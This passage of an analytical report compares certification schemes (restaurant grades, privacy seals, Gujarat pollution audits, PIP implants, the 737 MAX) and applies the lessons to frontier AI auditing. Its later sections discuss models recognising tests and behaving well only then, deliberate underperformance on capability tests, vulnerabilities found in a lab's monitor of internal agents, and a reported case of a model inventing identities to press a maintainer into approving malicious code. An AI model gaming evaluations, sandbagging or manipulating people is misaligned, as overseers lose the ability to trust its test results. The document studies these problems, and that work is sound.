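The grants, which averaged €1.6 million, may also impress investors more than a certificate would. Santoleri and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the grants themselves helped companies by endorsing them. They found that private equity increased only in the second year after the competition, later than patents did, although investors impressed by the announcement could have invested at once. The increase was also larger among companies that went on to file patents, which suggests that investors were responding to the results of the research.

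They also argued that if the money mattered, larger grants should do more. Larger grants did do more for patents and revenue. For private equity, however, the gain was 7.2 points with a smaller grant and 8.4 points with a larger one. A difference this small is roughly what we would expect if investors were responding to the endorsement, though the smaller grants may also have been enough to pay for a convincing prototype.

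### Studies that find an effect

The best evidence that government endorsement persuades investors is how soon they invest after a grant. *Signaling by Early Stage Startups*, by Fremeth, Islam and Marcus, compared American clean-energy start-ups that won government research grants between 2005 and 2011 with similar ones that didn't. The winners were 12% more likely to get venture capital afterwards, and the effect was strongest in the first two quarters after the grant. First-phase work on a Small Business Innovation Research grant is meant to take nine months, so investors who moved that quickly probably weren't waiting for the results. One winner, Alphabet Energy, received $150,000 to develop a way of generating power from waste heat, and raised $1 million from a venture capital firm three months later.

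The effect was larger for start-ups with few patents, as we would expect if a grant makes up for a thin record. But Alphabet Energy was already known to venture capitalists, and other winners may have been close to a deal when they applied. An endorsement that brings a deal forward by a few months helps the company but doesn't show that investors changed their minds about its quality. Like Lerner's study, this one matched winners with companies that looked similar, so it has the same weakness.

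Other comparisons of this kind disagree. *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program* found that companies that completed the program's second phase were more likely to get venture capital, and interpreted this as certification. But by then a company has received a lot of public money and probably has results to show investors. *A Different Certification Effect of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program* (Galope, 2016) found no significant effect of an award on later investment in start-ups.

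A Portuguese scheme provides evidence about banks rather than investors. Since 2008 a government agency has certified financially sound small companies, which also become eligible for a state guarantee on their bank loans. Bonfim, Custódio and Raposo (2021), in *The sensitivity of SME's investment and employment to the cost of debt*, found that during the financial crisis companies that narrowly qualified borrowed more, and at lower interest rates, than those that narrowly missed. This doesn't show whether the certificate itself persuaded banks, because they will lend more cheaply when the state shares the risk.

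The scheme, however, has two ratings, SME Leader and the higher SME Excellence. Comparing companies near the cutoff between them comes closer to isolating the label's effect. The agency announces its criteria only after companies have filed their accounts, so they can't adjust their figures to qualify. Bonfim and colleagues found that the higher rating made no significant difference to companies' finances but increased their sales growth, mainly after the crisis. They suggested that customers took the rating as a good sign. In their survey, more than half of the managers of certified companies said reputation was a very important reason for applying.

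The difference between banks and customers is plausible because the agency bases its ratings on companies' accounts, which banks can read before they lend. Few customers would think to ask a supplier for its accounts, and many wouldn't know what to look for. This explanation is a guess, because the study didn't observe what customers knew about the ratings.

Anyone testing whether government approval helps an AI developer win customers will face the same difficulty as Lerner. A large public contract brings revenue, experience and engineers' time as well as prestige. Banks and hospitals that then buy the same system may do so because they trust the government's judgement or because the product has improved. A developer that met the government's standard but lost the contract for lack of budget would make a better test.

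### What a null result can mean

If investors ignore an endorsement, that doesn't show that other people would or should. The investors may not have heard of it. Santoleri and colleagues thought this unlikely for the Seal of Excellence, because a matchmaking website for investors lists the companies that hold it and some funds mention it on their own sites. But the European Court of Auditors concluded that the seal was "not universally recognised", according to the news site Science|Business. Only 15% of respondents in the auditors' survey of nearly 4,000 researchers said the seal had helped them get funding elsewhere. The survey covered the EU's whole research programme, not just small companies.

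The seal was also common. In the average competition, 36 of every 93 applicants without a grant held it. Suppose an investor would want to back one in a hundred of these applicants, and all the ones she would back had the seal. Considering only companies with the seal would improve her odds from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 39, but she would still have to examine every company that had it. The seal would help her even less if some of the companies she would back lacked it.

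This would matter less to a hospital buying an AI system, because a hospital mainly wants to avoid a dangerous company, while an investor is looking for an exceptional one. If 10 of 100 suppliers were careless and an accurate mark went to the other 90, the mark would be too common to help an investor much in finding the best companies, but a hospital could avoid every careless supplier by buying only from those with the mark.

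A third explanation is that investors can check for themselves. The EU's experts worked remotely from a 30-page proposal. Investors can read the same proposal, meet the founders and ask to see the technology working, so the experts' opinion may add nothing to their own. Less expert buyers can't make these checks, so an accurate mark could help them even if professional investors ignored it. Professional investors may also need help with frontier AI, because they can judge a developer's sales and technology but are poorly placed to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

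The mark may also certify something that investors aren't looking for. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) found that businesses with SBIR awards pursue very different strategies from those with venture capital. An investor could believe that officials had chosen sound research and still see no prospect of the rapid growth she needs. Similarly, a safety certificate might do little for an AI developer's share price, because a safe company isn't necessarily profitable, but it might still give a school exactly the information it wants.

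Finally, the test may be uninformative, as Howell's rankings suggest. Santoleri and colleagues likewise found that rank barely predicted which companies with a grant or a seal would attract private equity. This may not be the officials' fault, since Howell cites a study in which a respected venture capital firm's own scores for business proposals did not predict success.

Of these explanations, an uninformative test would be the most harmful to less expert buyers. Investors who have seen many award winners fail can learn to ignore the award, but buyers of credence goods get no such feedback and may go on trusting a mark. Higher sales after a government endorsement would therefore show that it had persuaded customers, but not that it was accurate. The Portuguese study has this limitation because it measured whether companies with the higher rating sold more, not whether they served their customers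 better.

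## How have public marks worked where buyers could not check safety?

Researchers need a second measurement of what a mark certifies to check whether the mark is accurate, and for most marks nobody has made one. For some marks, outsiders later got their own evidence about restaurants from hospital records, about websites from automated tests, about factories from repeat inspections, about breast implants from ruptures, and about airliners from crashes.

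### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie studied the results in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. County inspectors had for years visited restaurants about twice a year, at random times. From January 1998 they also left a card after each visit. A restaurant got an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for a score in the 80s, a C for the 70s, and a card showing only the score for anything lower. Inspectors deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for signs of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet.

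The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 in late 1998. Changes in the scoring rules account for more than 10 of those points. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to the cards in cities that made restaurants display them.

Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A raised revenue by 5.7% and a B by 0.7%, while a C lowered it by 1%. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

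Some cities let owners decide whether to display the card. In those cities, restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A, so diners don't seem to have treated a missing card with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Press coverage had stressed that the cards were compulsory, without explaining that in many cities display was optional.

Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, which was their only direct evidence that food had become safer. The fall also helped them rule out the possibility that scores had risen because inspectors had become more generous. Owners have good reason to argue with inspectors, since a score of 89 instead of 90 may cost them thousands of dollars.

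Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26, they found a different cause for the fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at one large egg farm. Egg producers then adopted stricter safety rules, and infections fell.

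In Los Angeles, the rate of reported salmonella infections fell by a fifth between 1994 and 1997, before any restaurant had a grade card. In 1998 it fell by another 20%, but in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, it fell by 41%. Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. This gave a fall in hospital admissions of about 24%, compared with 27% in Los Angeles.

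In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned all its kitchens. That would not explain why infections began to fall years before the grades were introduced, or why they fell faster in Orange County, but the eggs explain both.

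Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenues, so the grades still seem to have changed where people ate. Without the hospital evidence, though, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Los Angeles inspected every restaurant, but a website gets a privacy seal only if it applies for one. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, a private organisation whose members included Microsoft and eBay. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

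Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared websites that had a seal with about half a million popular sites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its automated systems entered a new email address in every web form they found and counted the junk mail each address received. They also took the programs that sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer, and looked for spyware.

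| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Most TRUSTe members were trustworthy, but untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who saw the seal should have cut their odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. Untrustworthy sites were still more likely to have the seal when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

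Theory predicts this outcome when a test is easy and careless sellers want the mark at least as much as careful ones do. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. One member offered "free" gifts to people who signed up, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. A business like that probably gains more from winning a visitor's trust than a famous company that already has it.

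Edelman also found that none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only suggestive. But it fits his explanation that a poor seal can survive because users who are slow to learn still trust it on the basis of the good companies that joined first.

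TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. The failure rate is of little use unless we know which applicants failed. A stronger defence is that the seal concerned privacy policies and had no rule against spyware or large volumes of email, so a site could meet the standard and still infect a visitor's computer. Edelman replied to this point in the study by arguing that users take a seal as a general sign of good business. If so, TRUSTe may have applied its standard correctly to many of the bad sites he found, while visitors misunderstood what the standard was.

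The FTC (2015) later accused TRUSTe of neglecting even its own standard. It alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) that TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing and that its chief executive called the problems isolated. The payment was less than $200 for each review allegedly missed, while the seal cost some members up to $7,999 a year.

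BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly and required them to have a good record of handling complaints. Edelman considered its seal mildly informative, but the evidence is weak because it depends on three bad sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate had the opposite sign, though it was not statistically significant. Careful checking also made the scheme slow, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the scheme to new applicants. Slow checking would matter less for frontier AI, which has few developers to examine.

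### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine took fees from the websites they certified. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when examiners' income no longer depends on pleasing the companies they examine.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

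Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
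- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

In 29% of readings under the old system, the auditor reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. The new system cut these false passes by 80%.

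The old reports were a poor guide to whether a plant met the limit on particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at most 41 of those were within the limit. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44% at most.

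Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants where they faced the new rules, which suggests that the improvement came from the rules and not from more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. More accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had not been ready to act on them.

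Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes reinforce one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an audit firm known for leniency will keep getting work even if someone checks a few of its readings, and if nobody checks, a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. The researchers also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, though this evidence did not come from random assignment.

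Pollution is well suited to back-checks because a second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the readings. But plants in both groups knew the dates of the ordinary audits in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone. To sell implants in the European Union, a manufacturer needs the CE mark, which declares that a product meets the legal requirements. For high-risk devices, the manufacturer must first satisfy a notified body, usually a private company that a government has designated to make the checks. Designation is close to accreditation in the strict sense. PIP was free to choose its notified body and chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. European law did not require surprise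 visits to manufacturers at the time.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, counted 13 checks from 1997 to 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. PIP sold nearly a million of the implants. About 30,000 French women received them, and more than 18,000 have had them removed.

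PIP had begun using the unapproved gel by the end of 2002, and its accounts showed purchases of approved gel that were too small for the number of implants it made. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, noted that PIP bought none in 2004. Anyone who compared the purchases with the output could have seen that something was wrong without opening an implant.

The fraud came to light for a different reason in 2010, when the French health products agency noticed an unexplained rise in the rupture rate of PIP implants and sent inspectors to the factory, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. By then, buyers had relied on a false assurance for about seven years.

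TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived the certifier too, and criminal courts did find PIP's managers guilty of defrauding it. It adds that a notified body's job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. That may be a fair description of the job, but a patient who learned that an independent body had approved the manufacturer could easily have assumed that someone had checked what was inside the implants.

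The law left certifiers largely free to choose their checks, so the courts had to decide how much they must do. In 2017 the European court ruled that these certifiers, called notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the judgment confirmed that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue. Two German courts had already rejected the patient's claim in that case, partly because they thought announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

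French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal and sent the case to another appeal court, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that a court in Aix-en-Provence ordered payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The court said the certifier should have noticed that the gel PIP bought did not match the implants it made.

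In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of several appeal rulings. TÜV Rheinland called this another step in a continuing dispute, while Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. The court's reasons help explain the difference, because the dispute was partly about when the certifier should have noticed the fraud. The court faulted one ruling for excusing the certifier from surprise visits before September 2006, although the gel purchases had already given it a reason to make one. It found that another ruling contradicted itself by blaming the certifier for sales from April 2001, before the fraud began. In two 2024 decisions the court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise visits or to follow up suspicious facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*.

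### Boeing's own inspectors

While European law let PIP choose its certifier, American law let the aircraft manufacturer Boeing do part of the certifier's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, has too few engineers to check every detail of a new design, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid these employees.

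The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft did not know this. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled those officials.

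Boeing deceived officials who worked for the FAA itself, so delegation was only part of the problem. But an agency that leaves much of the detailed work to a manufacturer knows less itself, which makes it less able to catch a misleading answer. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

Outsiders could easily have missed how much the FAA relied on Boeing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American systems for auditing risky industries and gave aviation as an example of heavy public involvement in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. Airlines and passengers would have had even less reason than these researchers to suspect that Boeing's employees had approved parts of the aircraft on the state's behalf.

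Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, over a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve the people manufacturers choose to do certification work on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with them, but they are still the manufacturers' employees.

### Why the results differed

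| Scheme | Who chose and paid the examiner | Surprise checks | What exposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles grades | The county | Inspections at random times | The next inspection, about six months later |
| TRUSTe | The website | Few checks of any kind | Outside tests, complaints and lawsuits |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | None by the auditors | The researchers' own measurements |
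| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, using a central fund | Back-checks on a fifth of readings | Back-checks, usually within weeks |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | None | Ruptures, after about seven years |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, for the delegated work | Boeing's staff were already on site | A crash, after 19 months |

Gujarat's new system was the only scheme tested in an experiment, and the only one with strong evidence of both more honest examiners and better behaviour by the companies. The other schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, but they show how a mark can fail when a feature is missing.

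Discovering a false pass quickly limits how many people rely on it, but only if the certifier reacts. The 737 MAX kept its certificate after the first crash, and the second came less than five months later. Accidents would rarely expose a false pass in frontier AI, so a certifier would have to schedule repeat tests instead of waiting for harm.

When a company chooses and pays its examiner, the examiner can win business by being lenient. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing AI auditors from a pool. They also suggest that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, while private firms audit matters such as company governance. Their study compared how industries divide this work, but it did not test which division gives the most accurate results. Random assignment would also work less well for frontier AI than for Gujarat's factories, because a small group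 of qualified examiners would keep meeting the same few developers.

Surprise visits stop a company from preparing for an inspection. PIP knew its inspection dates in advance, so it had to hide its unapproved gel only on those days. An AI developer that runs the examiner's tests on its own computers may be able to recognise them. But the examiner could also buy ordinary access under another name, much as Stiftung Warentest buys products off the shelf, and demand internal records at short notice.

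To deter false passes, a penalty must be large and prompt. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate ones, and this penalty came within the same year. TRUSTe settled eight years after the first review it missed, and courts were still ruling on TÜV Rheinland's liability 14 years after PIP's fraud was discovered. A frontier developer could offer a certifier far more money than a textile factory could offer an auditor, so the penalty for a false pass in AI would need to be much heavier.

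## Can an examiner tell whether an AI developer's safety claims are true?

An examiner can recheck some AI safety claims almost as easily as the smoke from a Gujarat factory, but has no way to test others. The table lists four common claims, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Safety claim | What an examiner needs | What a pass can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model for this danger" | The test records, the exact version of the model, and interviews with the testers | The test may have been a poor one |
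| "A safeguard blocks dangerous requests" | The system as customers get it, its current settings, and time to attack it | A more patient attacker may get through |
| "The model lacks this dangerous ability" | The model with its safeguards off, expert testers and plenty of computing power | The testers may not have known how to bring the ability out |
| "The system will not cause a disaster" | A vast number of realistic trials, or a sound argument about how the system works | Nobody may have thought of the way it fails |

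### Checking tests and safeguards

An examiner can check whether a developer ran a test by comparing the published result with the raw logs and repeating a random sample of the trials. The examiner can also check the computing bill, because a hundred thousand trials use a lot of computing time. PIP's gel purchases could have exposed its fraud in a similar way. The examiner also needs a list of every test the developer ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

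A developer can run a test and still learn little from it. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that, because of its sample size and framing, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A certificate that Anthropic had surveyed its staff would have been accurate but almost useless for judging that risk.

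An examiner can confirm that a safeguard is on by checking the live system's settings, but must attack it to find out whether it works. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's account of the institute's first trends report. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Certifying that testers needed several hours is much more useful than certifying that safeguards are in place, because a buyer can compare that time with how long the attackers she worries about would keep trying, although a single attacker who succeeds can publish the method for everyone else.

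Customers have no way to attack other safeguards, which protect against a developer's own AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production systems, but this is a new safety claim that someone would also have to check, and METR had not verified it.

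### Showing that an ability is absent

The evidence that a model can't do something dangerous is that testers tried to make it do so and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the testers would find such an ability 60% of the time when it exists, their failure to find it should lower her estimate to 29%. If they would find it 95% of the time, her estimate should fall to 5%.

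Testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities requires a good deal of access. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be capable of explaining how to make one, so testers need a version without safeguards, as well as the tools and computing power that a determined criminal might have. A developer that runs its own tests has little reason to be so thorough, because a low score makes its model look safer.

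An examiner's work is also getting more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the examiner has to build a harder test to find out how much more the model can do.

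Such tests can themselves cause harm. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that during a test by the UK institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Why testing misses rare disasters

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*, because *e*^−3 is just under 0.05. This gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, an examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

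| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for one in a million from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a system that handles 100 million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day, which may be far too often. To show that it would fail less than once a year on average, an examiner would need the equivalent of three years of real use without a failure. That much testing may be practical for a specialist tool with few users, but not for a system that half the world uses.

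Judging a developer by its accident record is no quicker. The careless developer in the earlier example had a one-in-fifty chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. An examiner relying only on a clean record would need about 150 years to rule out a risk that high.

These figures are also optimistic because they assume independent trials. Testers who write 3,000 questions and rephrase each one a thousand ways have three million trials, but a model that handles one version of a question well will probably handle the others well too. The evidence may then be worth little more than 3,000 trials, which would only rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

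The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system fails in one of every thousand of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit that three million clean trials seemed to establish. Running more trials of the same kind would never reveal these failures.

Criminals make the problem worse because they don't choose their requests at random. If one phrasing in a billion defeats the safeguards, three million random trials will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

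Testers need far fewer trials if they know which uses are dangerous. Suppose serious failures happen only in a recognisable 1 in 1,000 uses, such as when an AI agent controls a hospital's network. Then 3,000 clean trials of that situation would be enough to rule out an overall failure rate of one in a million. But the trials can't show that failures happen only there, so the examiner also needs an argument about how the system works, which means studying the model's internals, its training and the company's procedures.

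### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An AI model could also behave well only during tests, even if nobody programmed it to, for example because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that a task looks like a test.

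Test results can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one of every hundred tempting situations, and a safe model never does. The dangerous model has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without misbehaving, so a clean result should raise an examiner's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves well in them. Only the other 30 trials can reveal the danger, so the model has a 74% chance of a clean result, and the examiner's confidence should rise only from 50% to 57%.

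If it is a matter of chance which tests the model recognises, running ten times as many would make up for the ones it does. More trials will help much less if it recognises tests by something they have in common, such as invented company names. The examiner doesn't know what share the model recognises, so can't correct for it. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability could also hide the ability by doing badly on purpose.

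An examiner can build tests from records of real use, look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. For any of these, the examiner needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the material. An examiner with neither can buy ordinary access under another name, but can then test only the public version of the model, with its safeguards on.

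### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

Findings about an AI system can go out of date even faster than a certificate of intent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and users keep discovering new uses for them. If a developer makes two changes a week, and each has a 2% chance of invalidating a finding, the finding has a 67% chance of still being true after ten weeks and 12% after a year.

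They recommend that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Examiners would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated checks would track what changes daily. A public mark would then have to be an entry in a live register, where a hospital could check whether the mark still covered the version it was using.

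### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the examiner has to take on trust.

| Level | What the examiner does | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly judges a particular system | Yes. It is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI |
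| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company | They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

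An examiner can't yet reach AAL-4, so any certificate issued today depends on the company not having deceived the examiner. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP depended on the same thing.

Throughout the history of public marks, buyers have imagined a more thorough examination than the one that took place. The scale would help with this problem only if buyers learned what the levels mean, since they could easily mistake "AAL-1" for the highest level. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. Still, the authors acknowledge that the two higher levels need more research.

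They want private auditors to do most of this work, partly so that society doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. The state would give final approval to the standards of an "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an audit firm's accreditation (in the strict sense of the word).

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows what an examiner can learn from inside a company. Anthropic had written in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly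 attribute the difference to AI.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

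METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A composite of many benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

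METR had access to the private version of the August report and found that the public version had understated the company's own view. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without seeing the private version.

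METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and such a finding may go out of date in days or weeks.

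A lighter examination would probably have missed the understatement. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. A reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether the argument follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

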